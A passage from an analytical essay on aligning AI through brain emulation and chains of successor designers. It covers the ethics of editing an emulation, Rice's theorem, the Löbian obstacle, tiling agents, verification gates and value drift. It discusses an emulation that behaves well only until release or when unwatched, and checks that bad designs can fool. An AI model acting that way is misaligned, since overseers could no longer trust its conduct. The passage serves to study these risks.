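Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, has several of these problems at once. She starts out too incoherent to have beliefs or desires and goes through a stage like dreaming or psychosis before she can think clearly. Because she is a composite of many brains, OpenMind, the company that made her, has no original to check her against, so it has to put in her values itself.

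When Emma thinks something unwelcome, such as that humans shouldn't dominate AI, the company either deletes the thought or makes her feel fear or anxiety whenever she has it, until she stops having it. The process makes her new values feel authentic to her. The company tests whether these values survive bereavement, betrayal and social exclusion, and adjusts her again when they don't. It then tests groups of copies of her for about ten billion subjective years, giving them apparent chances to conspire against humanity. Finally, it sells her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

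Bradley and Saad count ten ways this wrongs her: the company creates her merely as a tool, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. There may be others that humans can't imagine. OpenMind might reply that her life is good overall and that she would otherwise never have existed. Bradley and Saad answer that giving a colleague a pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch them, and that pleasure for a later Emma can't make up for what the company did to an earlier one it deleted. OpenMind might also say that a less ethical rival would win the race if it slowed down. But if every company reasons this way, together they create the race that each uses as an excuse. Emma's consent couldn't settle the matter either, because the company would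 have to shape her mind before she could give it.

Apart from these ethical arguments, the story also makes it harder to believe that Emma's values are good. She has reason to behave well until her release whatever her values are, just as a prisoner can follow the rules without sharing the prison's aims. OpenMind deals with this by deceiving her about when she is free. Her sincere account of her values is weak evidence too, because the company made those values feel sincere to her. If she ever learns what the company did, she will have good reason to hate the people responsible.

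One of OpenMind's safeguards is to give Emma a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. This might make her a safer office worker, but it would be especially awkward for an emulation that designs AI, because a designer who can't bear to think about her values will have trouble passing them on to a successor.

A laboratory that scanned one well-chosen person could skip much of this, because the copy would already have a coherent mind and a moral education. The laboratory would still be tempted to deceive and edit the copy, because it would want to know how the copy behaves when the copy thinks nobody is watching. Bradley and Saad don't claim that it is impossible to make such a mind safe while treating it decently.

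### Whether people understand copied minds well enough

The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects emulation in his book *Human Compatible*. He argues that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent visitor from outer space, or an AI made by any method that guarantees people won't understand how it works. He counts making "souped-up electronic copies of human brains" among these methods, and says no more about such copies because they are "so obviously a bad idea".

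In his review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Hanson objects that emulations are basically human minds, so any argument that they are too opaque to control is also an argument against allowing more humans. A commenter replies that prison and the death penalty wouldn't work the same way on emulations. If one copy commits a crime, it isn't clear whether to punish that copy or all of them, and humans might be too weak to punish any. The commenter adds that an argument against giving power to sociopaths isn't an argument against giving it to humans in general, even though all sociopaths are human.

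Russell seems to want people to understand how the machine works, while Hanson seems content with the way people understand their neighbors, which doesn't require knowing anything about neurons. Hanson's kind of understanding would probably be enough for a copy that ran at human speed and couldn't multiply. But people trust their neighbors partly because no neighbor can do a year's planning overnight or make copies of themselves. Russell's objection is therefore strong against a fast and heavily edited emulation, but fairly weak against a new and unmodified one.

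The other side's best argument draws on psychology and psychiatry. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an argument by Jilk and colleagues that AI should be inspired by the human brain because people know a great deal about human drives, and so can anticipate what might go wrong with such a system and plan a good training program for it. The argument is even stronger for an emulation of a particular person. If the scan was harmless, a psychiatrist could ask the copy and the original the same questions. The original's family could also say whether the copy seemed colder than it should. Neither check is possible for a de novo AI, because it isn't a copy of anyone.

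Everitt and colleagues also cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky's objection that an emulated brain may behave less morally than the physical one because its surroundings and abilities are so different. Psychiatrists trained on patients who live at normal speed and can't copy themselves, and even among these patients, a charming manipulator can sometimes fool them. Jilk and colleagues reply that it will probably be hard to prove things about any highly capable AI, so evidence about an emulation should be compared with other imperfect evidence. By that standard, the emulation does well at first, but its advantage shrinks as it becomes less like anything psychiatrists have seen.

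### Values that are only partly human

Most of these failures would damage the copy's values without erasing them. The copy might still love its friends but lose interest in strangers, or want people to be happy but not free. The outcome could therefore be less extreme than with de novo AI, which may have no reason to keep anyone alive if its builders give it the wrong goal. An emulation with damaged values would probably keep people alive, but in a world much worse than it could be.

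The first emulation could also do something worse than kill everyone. An AI that wants only to make paperclips has no motive for cruelty, but some humans enjoy cruelty, and others think certain people deserve to suffer forever. The commenter who described the chief executive suspects that at least one living person would recreate Hell if they could.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best future is worth 100 and extinction 0, and de novo AI gives an even chance of each, for an average of 50. Suppose emulation gives a 20 percent chance of the best future, a 65 percent chance of a mediocre one worth 40, a 10 percent chance of extinction, and a 5 percent chance of something worth −100. Its average is 41, slightly worse than de novo AI, even though it cuts the risk of extinction from 50 percent to 10. If the mediocre future is worth 70, emulation's average rises to about 60, which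 is better than de novo AI. If the worst outcome is worth −1,000 and the mediocre one is still worth 40, the average falls to −4. People who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to start with an emulation, because they value the outcomes differently.

### If only a copy can share a person's values

Besides its claims about sufficiency, the uploading post makes two claims about necessity. *Weak upload necessity* is the claim that it is very difficult in practice to build something smarter than a typical person and aligned with her unless it is built around an emulation of her, openly or not. *Strong upload necessity* is the claim that a perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation. The author calls the strong claim "reasonably plausible" and thinks there is a decent chance it holds for nearly everyone.

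The author reasons that a person's values may be about as complicated as her whole mind, so the only way to find out exactly what she would want would be to run her mind. Many values also refer to the person who has them. The author, for example, wants to solve math problems for the next ten thousand years and wouldn't be satisfied if something else solved them. The best counterexample in the post is a completely selfless altruist, who might have nearly the same values as other altruists without being a copy of any of them. The author concedes that this may be an exception but suspects that each altruist would build a slightly different ideal world.

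Premise 4 allows the designer to put the right values in by means other than copying. If strong necessity holds, no designer can do this perfectly, and the first de novo successor will differ from the copied researcher in some of its values. Looking for proof of a perfect match would then be pointless, and the designer would instead have to find out how large the difference is and whether it matters.

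A small mismatch in values might not matter much. A successor that cared slightly less about mathematics than its designer would threaten no one, and people have never had perfectly aligned children or employees. The author also says that the emulation drifts away from its original. Weak necessity is more worrying in practice, because it implies that even a fairly good match would be very hard to get.

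There is one way around premise 4. An AI that learns what someone wants by watching her and working with her might need a better and better model of her, until the model amounted to an emulation. The author expects that if this kind of training ever succeeds, it will probably be for this reason. Such a successor would inherit values by copying, but it would also have to run a human mind, and the laboratory asked for a new design because that cost too much. If the laboratory paid anyway, it could at least build the successor from the scan it had on file, rather than from a copy that had since lived for 250 years.

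## What can and cannot be proved about a successor's values

Premise 5 is that a designer cannot fully verify the values of the AI it has designed. The strongest verification would be a mathematical proof, because a correct proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. If the copied researcher could prove that the new system would always care about people, the laboratory wouldn't need to wonder how it behaves when nobody is watching. Logicians have known since the 1950s that some proofs of this sort are impossible, but those aren't quite the proofs the laboratory needs.

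### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Rice published a theorem about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. It covers any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as never sending a launch order to a missile. According to the theorem, no checking program can examine any given program and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether it has such a property.

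The proof is by contradiction. If a perfect checker existed, we could take one safe program and one unsafe one, and write a third program that runs the checker on its own code. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can obtain its own code.) The third program would behave like the unsafe one if the checker returned "safe", and like the safe one if the checker returned "unsafe". Either result would be wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

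Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this construction to AI systems that propose updates to themselves. They prove that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, because somebody can always submit a candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Letting the gate flip coins does not help. If such a gate were wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could work through every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more likely verdict, which would give a perfect gate without coins.

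A laboratory might ask only for a program that finds one good successor in a list of proposals. Moser and colleagues prove that this is also impossible in general. The list might contain copies of the current system and one real candidate, written to be bad exactly when the search program picks it. The program then either picks a bad successor or picks nothing and misses a good one.

These are worst cases, and a decent emulation wouldn't design a successor to defeat the laboratory's checker. But something similar could happen by accident if training rewarded the successor for passing the check, and Moser and colleagues regard their theorem as the formal counterpart of that problem. A program can also be hard to check without being designed to defeat the checker. For example, a program might be harmless unless it finds an exception to some unproved conjecture about whole numbers. Determining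 whether that program is safe would settle the conjecture.

None of this rules out a proof about one particular program. We can tell without a universal checker that a program which prints "hello" and stops will not launch a missile. Proofs also exist for much larger programs, such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code worked correctly. It was feasible partly because the developers had designed the kernel with the proof in mind.

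A verified compiler is an even closer parallel, because its product is another program. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. Such a proof is possible because the original program already specifies the behavior in full, and the compiler only has to translate it.

The laboratory could therefore demand a proof with every successor and reject any design that lacks one. It would lose some good designs, but that isn't dangerous. It would also have to give up trained systems like today's language models, which have no readable plan for a proof to follow. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both never wrong and never too cautious, but a careful laboratory can accept too much caution, so the theorem alone gives premise 5 little support.

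An easier alternative to proof is to run every candidate for a limited time and keep the one with the best score. Moser and colleagues show that, with a finite list of candidates and a fixed time limit, a program can always find one that improves this limited score if one exists. But they also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. Suppose the test lasts one day, and each new system does slightly more good than the last on the first day but slightly more harm on every later day. After fifty updates, the newest system would have the best test score even though it was the worst overall.

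### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

The developers of seL4 could specify in advance what the kernel should do with every request. Nobody can do this for a successor smarter than the copied researcher designing it, because the laboratory wants the successor to think of things the researcher would not. If the researcher could list the right action for every situation, it could follow the list itself instead of designing a successor.

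A designer who can't predict what a successor will do might still trust it because of general facts about how it reasons. Similarly, a programmer who always loses to her own chess program can't predict its next move, but she can predict that it will win because she knows how it chooses moves. In a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called the problem of trusting a successor in this way Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than their author. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat Vingean reflection as a requirement for any theory of trust between agents, meaning that the theory must allow an agent to trust another whose actions it can't predict.

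The simplest way to meet this requirement is to build a successor that acts only after proving, in some formal theory, that the action is safe. The designer follows the same rule. Building a successor is an action, so the designer must first prove that building this one is safe. Under this plan, the designer doesn't need to know which actions the successor will take, only that the successor will prove each one safe first. The plan fails at a step that most people would take without noticing.

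### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the theory in which both agents write their proofs, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference that covers at least ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". The designer would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code lets it take an action only after it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes action *a*, then □(*a* is safe).
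3. Therefore *a* is safe.

Step 3 follows from step 2 only with the further assumption that if T proves "*a* is safe", then *a* is safe. The designer can't predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs this assumption for every possible action. If the successor may reason about anything, the designer needs □P → P for every claim P. This means that T's proofs are reliable, which anyone who uses T presumably believes.

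But the designer can't prove it in T. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. A theory that could prove □P → P for every P would therefore prove every P, including that 0 = 1 and that every action is safe. The designer could then approve any action, so its approval would not be evidence of safety.

Löb's proof begins with a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to "if there is a proof of L in T, then P", or □L → P. Sentences that refer to themselves in this way are legitimate in arithmetic, by the same technique that Kurt Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems. Now suppose that T proves □P → P, and reason inside T:

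1. If there is a proof of L, there is also a proof that there is a proof of L, because T can check its own proofs. In symbols, □L → □□L.
2. L amounts to □L → P. So a proof of L and a proof of □L together make a proof of P. Hence □L → □P.
3. By the supposition, □P → P. Hence □L → P.
4. But □L → P is what L amounts to, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can also prove □L. Together with line 3, this gives P.

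For example, suppose T proves that releasing a certain virus is unsafe. The successor will release the virus only if it finds a proof in T that doing so is safe, and the designer wants to prove that this will never happen. T would be inconsistent if it proved the release both safe and unsafe, so the designer only has to prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The designer therefore can't rule out that its successor will release the virus, although both can prove that releasing it is unsafe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes the result as an agent that can't justify "even obviously safe rewrites" of itself.

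Löb's argument still works for real machines, which can search only for proofs up to some length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, building on work by Andrew Critch. Its example is a program that cooperates with an opponent if it can find a sufficiently short proof that the opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, each copy's cooperation depends on the other's search, which seems circular. But by the bounded theorem, both searches succeed if the length limit is high enough, so the copies cooperate.

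Löb's theorem can help agents that reason about each other, but the same self-fulfilling quality can also be a weakness. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* considers a policy that trusts its own verification. If such a policy can conclude that a claim would be correct once accepted, it will accept the claim, and somebody could design a risky claim with this feature.

### A weaker theory in every generation

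The designer can't prove that T is reliable, but it may be able to prove that a weaker theory is. Let T₀ be a basic theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. Now imagine three generations:

- The first designer reasons in T₂. It can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₁, because T₂ includes the assumption that T₁ is reliable.
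- That successor reasons in T₁, so it can approve a successor of its own that acts on proofs in T₀.
- The third system reasons in T₀. It can't approve another system that acts on proofs in T₀, so it would have to find something weaker still.

Starting higher up makes the chain longer but doesn't remove the problem. A designer that begins with T₁₀₀ allows for a hundred approvals, and somebody has to choose that number before the chain begins. The assumptions lost along the way hardly ever matter in ordinary engineering, so the last system might be far more capable than the first at everything except approving a successor. It would then have to stop or build the next system without a proof. If its owners had competitors, they would probably prefer that it build.

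A human mathematician avoids this obstacle because someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic will normally trust proofs from them without asking for a proof that they are reliable. An emulation would do the same, since it is a copy of someone who has never acted only on proofs. The obstacle therefore applies to designers that hold themselves to a strict standard of proof, and not directly to the emulation, which is the first link in the chain. Those strict designers are the ones one would otherwise trust most to preserve values over many generations. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle limit self-improvement without making it impossible. This seems right, but a system that improves itself by relaxing its standards offers little reassurance.

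### Attempts to get around the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, their term for agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, reports that technical methods can avoid the Löbian obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles. Roughly, one method replaces the numbered sequence of theories with an unspecified number κ, and each agent trusts what its successor proves with κ reduced by one. Because the value of κ is never specified, every generation can use the same theory. The method is ingenious, but it is hard to say what κ represents in the real world, or why an agent should believe that it never reaches zero.

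A more recent post, *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests proving that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving safety itself. A designer reasoning in T can't prove that everything T proves is true, but it can prove that a successor will always have a proof before it acts. If the designer accepts this as sufficient, it can approve a successor that uses the same theory. The post warns that the method will be brittle. The method also leaves out the step from "there is a proof" to "it is safe", which somebody outside T has to take on trust, though that may be acceptable to a laboratory run by people who already believe in T.

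An agent that trusts its successors too easily has the opposite problem. Suppose it has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it needn't press it today. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday. Each day's argument seems good, but the button never gets pressed. *Problems of Self-reference* calls this the procrastination paradox and finds that naive designs in its formal model suffer either from this or from the Löbian obstacle. Similarly, each system in the chain of designers might leave a difficult check to its more capable successor.

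Many researchers have since turned from proof to probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99.9 percent confident in its successor's conclusions hasn't assumed that they are all true, so the Löbian objection doesn't apply. A reply in the forum thread *seeking collaborators* gives this as a reason for losing interest in the Löbian approach, because the probabilistic results look strong enough and their solutions "much less suspicious".

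To use probability here, an agent needs sensible degrees of belief about mathematics, including claims it hasn't yet had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide them, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a solution called logical induction. They treat probabilities as prices in a betting market and require that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner whose probabilities meet this requirement, called a logical inductor, eventually comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it learns only that it will later give a claim a probability above 90 percent, it gives the claim a probability of about 90 percent or more now.

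This is the kind of self-trust that T could not have, but it has two serious limits. First, the guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that the early beliefs of a logical inductor "can be almost anything", so the guarantee doesn't help a laboratory that wants to approve a successor this year. Second, the guarantee is only about beliefs, so it doesn't rule out a successor that has excellent beliefs about what would hurt people and no objection to hurting them.

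### Tiling with expected utility

*Understanding Trust* deals with goals more directly. In it, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other, given the chance. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions in this sense. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they are in.

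This theory was chosen because many agents would otherwise want to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent disposed to pay gains $45 on average. An ordinary agent will refuse after seeing heads, because paying would then only lose it money. Before the flip, it would therefore want to change itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it has no need to change itself.

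Demski and colleagues first prove a simple theorem about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. If the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is because for any policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally good policy with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later self.

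Their main theorem is about an agent that makes one choice at a time. The agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule but doesn't know what they will be, so the result respects the Vingean principle. The proof requires several strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not force further modifications. The agent must avoid coordination failures between its own choices. For example, if pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5 and pressing one of each earns nothing, it might press red merely because it expects to press red the other time. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

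The fairness assumption may be the worst problem for the story of the copied researcher. It would be unfair, in this sense, to punish an agent for running on one kind of chip rather than another. Under premise 3, the laboratory would prefer a cheaper system to an emulation even if the two behaved identically. The theorem shows that certain agents have no reason to change in a world that doesn't penalize their design, so it doesn't apply here.

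Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. Demski's *understanding trust project update* describes a 2025 follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. In the follow-up, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its circuits by walking into a wall.

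*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choice can be wrong by at most ε, the agent might prefer a self-modification by at most ε. Similar errors elsewhere in the argument add up, so three errors of 0.01 each could make a modification look better by at most 0.03. The paper then shows that an agent that keeps learning can reduce its average error to zero, given further conditions on its environment or how much it explores.

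An agent's average error can shrink towards zero even if it never stops making large errors, as long as they become increasingly rare. It might make one on its 10th decision, its 100th, its 1,000th and so on. For most purposes this would be fine, but if the agent occasionally decides what its successor will value, one of those errors might be in such a decision.

A tiling theorem would also not show that the values are good. An agent that wants only paperclips can tile, and the better it tiles, the harder it will be to correct. Tiling could carry good values from the second system to the tenth, but someone would still have to get them into the first de novo system. That requires trust between two different kinds of mind. *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from the research training program MATS, proposes to study this with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific progress and the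 other AI progress, and to ask when the first should trust the second. The page also quotes Demski's view that "fundamental unknowns" remain about how one agent can trust another.

### What the proof would have to be about

The labor of writing proofs is a much weaker objection to all of this than it was a few years ago, when it would have been sufficient on its own. If a kernel of under 9,000 lines needs 200,000 lines of proof, an entire AI system might need more than any team could write. But in 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of several famous open problems in mathematics, and a capable emulation or its successors could presumably use such systems too. Checking a proof is easier than writing one, because a small program can do it line by line.

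Proving that a successor has the right values requires a formal specification of those values. The seL4 team had a formal specification to check their kernel against, but nobody has one for caring about people. A proof that the successor satisfies a wrong specification would be worse than no proof, because the laboratory would stop looking for problems.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, show how hard it would be to specify the values a successor should have. They imagine a genie who will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, exactly as stated and forever. If we ask it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with identical tiny minds that each repeat one pleasant experience. If we ask it to minimize suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If we ask it to satisfy human desires, it might alter our brains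 so that we want only to lie on the ground, because that is easiest. A list of rules does no better, since rules can conflict, and even the single rule "never harm a human" gives no answer when every option harms somebody. Philosophers have spent more than two thousand years looking for a moral theory without such consequences.

Brain emulation, which Muehlhauser and Helm leave out of their discussion, suggests a way to avoid writing the values down. An emulation is a program, so a formal specification can refer to it. Instead of defining kindness, the specification could require the successor to do only what the copied researcher would approve of after hearing a full description of it and thinking about it for a year. This requirement would be exact, at least if someone also defined "approve" and "full description". The ability to refer to a particular person's judgment in a formula is probably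 the most interesting advantage emulation offers for verification, since no biological person can appear in one.

Proving anything useful about the successor's values would still be very difficult. The designer would have to prove facts about the judgments of the researcher's simulated brain, which was not designed to make such proofs possible. The successor might find descriptions that are accurate but reliably manipulate the researcher. The researcher would also have to understand the options well enough to judge them.

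The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer addresses the last difficulty in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He argues that a superintelligent AI will probably have options that no human could have thought of and that our concepts don't fit well. He can't give a direct example, because any option he could describe would be one a human could think of. Instead, he imagines that ants have somehow managed to make humans serve them.

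In one of Conitzer's scenarios, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on huge farms and release them next to ant colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this beforehand, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would want to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a right answer, since an ant that understood physics would hardly be an ant any more. A specification based on what the researcher would approve has the same problem once the successor's options are far enough beyond the researcher's understanding.

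One reply borrows Armstrong's idea of a chain in which each AI checks the next. If the steps were small, each system could explain its new ideas to its designer, and so on back to people. Conitzer allows that humans may be able to understand far more than they do now, given enough time and help from AI. But he sees no reason to be confident that they could understand everything important, and mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He also expects that an AI just capable enough to build a superintelligence, as every designer late in the chain would be, would understand that mind's perspective about as poorly as we do.

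Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. One of these problems is whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them without our help, and how we specify its values would matter less, though people might not like what it discovered. If there are none, any error in the specification would remain, because the successor would have nothing else to correct it by.

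People can write formal specifications for more modest properties. A designer might prove that a successor can't use more than a certain amount of computing power, or that it takes only actions from an approved list. These proofs would be worth having, but they wouldn't establish what the successor wants. The limits could also prevent it from helping. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, humans may take only those actions that ants can recognize. When a fungus attacks the colonies, the humans can lead infected ants away from the others, but they can't use a fungicide, because no ant could understand what it was. The fungus spreads, and many of the colonies collapse.

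## How errors build up over generations and what checks could stop them

If nobody can prove what values a successor has, the laboratory will have to approve successors on weaker evidence, and it may eventually approve a bad one. Premise 6 is that nobody outside the chain would catch the mistake. Chalmers described two routes to such a mistake, a crisis that forces a hasty successor and an unforeseen side effect. In either case, he expects one powerful system with the wrong values to be enough for disaster by human standards. The system needn't be hostile. One that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence would probably not keep humans around in the long run.

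### A simple model of the chain

Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of producing a successor with bad values, independently of the others, and a bad system never produces a good one. The chance that twenty generations in a row turn out well is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one.

Now add a check that catches a share *c* of the bad designs, and have the designer start again whenever the check rejects one. If *e* is the original failure rate, the failure rate among accepted designs is

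e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

For example, if *e* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.8, then 50 of every 1,000 designs are bad and the check rejects 40 of them. That leaves 10 bad designs among the 960 it accepts, or about 1 percent. The table gives results for this check and some others.

| Check | Failure rate per generation | Chance that all twenty generations are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Catches 20% of bad designs | 4.0% | 44% |
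| Catches 80% of bad designs | 1.0% | 81% |
| Catches 80% at first, then 4 points fewer each generation | 1.0% rising to 4.8% | 55% |
| Three independent checks that each catch 80% | 0.04% | 99% |
| The same three, but one bad design in ten fools them all | 0.56% | 89% |

The formula assumes that the check never rejects a good design. If it also rejected half of the good ones, the designer would need more attempts, each giving a bad design another chance to pass. The failure rate would double to about 2 percent, and the chance of twenty good generations would fall from 81 to 66 percent. An overly strict check can therefore do harm if it rejects designs more or less at random.

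In the crisis Chalmers describes, a careless designer builds a generation that nobody checks. If one such generation out of twenty had a 30 percent chance of failure and the check worked normally for the other nineteen, the overall chance of success would drop from 81 to 57 percent.

The fourth row is probably closest to the story of the copied researcher, whose checks get worse as the designs outgrow it. By the twentieth generation the check hardly works, and another twenty generations with no working check would lower the chain's chance of success to 20 percent. If the check had kept catching 80 percent of bad designs, the chance would be 66 percent.

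The last two rows show why it matters whether checks fail together. If they failed independently, a few mediocre checks would be almost as good as a perfect one. But if some bad designs fool every check, adding more checks can't raise the chance of success above about 90 percent. Dung and Mai raise this problem in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for "defense in depth", the strategy of combining several imperfect safety techniques so that at least one might work. The danger is greater in the chain because the same designer may produce both the successor and the tests. A designer that didn't realize loneliness hurts people would be unlikely to build a successor that tried to prevent loneliness, or to test whether it did.

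Correlated failures across generations can also lower the total risk. Suppose the whole 5 percent risk came from one uncertainty, such as whether the researcher's method of instilling values works at all. If the method worked once, it would work every time, so a chain of twenty generations would have a 95 percent chance of success without any checks. The 36 percent figure assumes that every generation brings a new risk. This seems more realistic if each designer invents new methods than if they all reuse one that works.

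### Chains with no planned end

At any fixed failure rate above zero, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail. A chain has a real chance of lasting forever only if its failure rate falls quickly. If the rate starts at 5 percent and halves every generation, the rates add up to only 10 percent, and the chance that the chain never fails is about 90 percent. If the rate is 5 percent divided by the number of the generation, the sum grows without limit, so the chain will eventually fail. That could still take a long time, since this chain has about a 49 percent chance of surviving a million generations.

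Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, requires the risks to have a finite sum and adds a second condition, that the system must go on accepting improvements forever. Without it, the safest policy would be to reject everything. Scrivens considers a gate that sorts proposed changes by their measurable features, much as a spam filter sorts email. Let δ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts and *t* the share of safe ones. If safe and unsafe changes sometimes look alike, then

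t ≤ C × δ^β,

where C and β depend on how much they overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. So if the gate gets stricter and δ approaches zero, *t* must approach zero too. Unless δ falls only just fast enough to keep the total risk finite, the gate will accept a limited number of improvements and then more or less stop. In Scrivens's worked example, a million proposals with a total risk allowance of 1 let such a gate accept at most the equivalent of 87 improvements. A gate that relies on proof could accept about 500,000.

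Scrivens's own proof-based gate accepts only small changes to a system's parameters. If we know how much a parameter change can alter behavior and how far the system is from a fixed safety boundary, we can work out which changes are too small to cross it. In Scrivens's test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate accepted about 35 percent of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, provided that the estimate of how much behavior could change was correct. This is promising for adjusting an existing system, but an emulation and its successor, if built from scratch, have no parameters in common, so there is no small change to measure. Somebody would also have to define the safety boundary for caring about people, which raises the specification problem again.

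### Why approving every step is not enough

In the model so far, values are either good or bad. A successor's values might instead differ slightly from its designer's, and the designer might notice the difference and not mind.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with Gandhi, who is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to commit murder. He takes five, because a man with 95 percent of Gandhi's reluctance still seems safe. But he then judges the next offer with that reduced reluctance, and is willing to take five more. After twenty rounds he has no reluctance left, even though he approved of each round when he agreed to it.

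A chain of designers can drift in the same way. Suppose each system's values are one unit away from its designer's, and every designer accepts a difference of that size. If the differences are in random directions, they partly cancel, and the hundredth system's values will typically be about ten units from the researcher's. If they all point the same way, perhaps because training always favors whatever takes the fewest resources, the distance will be a hundred units.

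Suppose that before each new step, somebody compares the current system with the original researcher and corrects half of the difference. The distance then settles at about 1.2 units if the steps are random and 2 units if they all go the same way, no matter how long the chain runs. Even a crude correction can prevent unlimited drift if it is made regularly and always toward the same point. Approval by the previous generation can't do this, because the previous generation has drifted too.

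Stuart Armstrong made a similar point about moral arguments in *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*. Some arguments in population ethics use trillions of small steps, such as adding a few happy people or making happiness more equal. Each step seems acceptable, but they end in a world where trillions of people suffer terribly and a much larger number of happy people supposedly make up for this. Someone who reasons "differentially" accepts the conclusion because each step was sound. Someone who reasons "integrally" looks at where the steps have led and may reject the argument even without knowing which step was wrong. For the chain, integral reasoning would mean asking the original researcher to judge the tenth system directly, instead of asking the ninth system whether the latest change was acceptable.

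In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong explains why such a process can settle on bad values. His example is a person trying to make all their moral beliefs consistent. The person stops when their current morality no longer gives them any urge to change it, regardless of the beliefs they started with. Mistakes tend to end the process early. Someone struggling to reconcile respect for traditional cultures with individual freedom could make the problem much easier by dropping one of the two, and a value dropped this way rarely comes back.

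One problem Armstrong lists with this structure is that an AI could create a dangerously different successor. Tiling might even be a bad sign, because a chain may start to tile as soon as its values have lost their complexity.

Armstrong suggests several remedies, including preventing the errors, specifying the right values in advance, working out what bad stopping points look like so as to avoid them, and staying close to the starting point, which is what the regular corrections do. A commenter proposed that no change should be allowed to make a morality simpler, and a similar idea appears in one of Armstrong's earlier posts. This rule would have blocked the person who dropped freedom. But another commenter pointed out that it would also block someone who applies different moral rules to different races from giving that up, because doing so would make their morality simpler.

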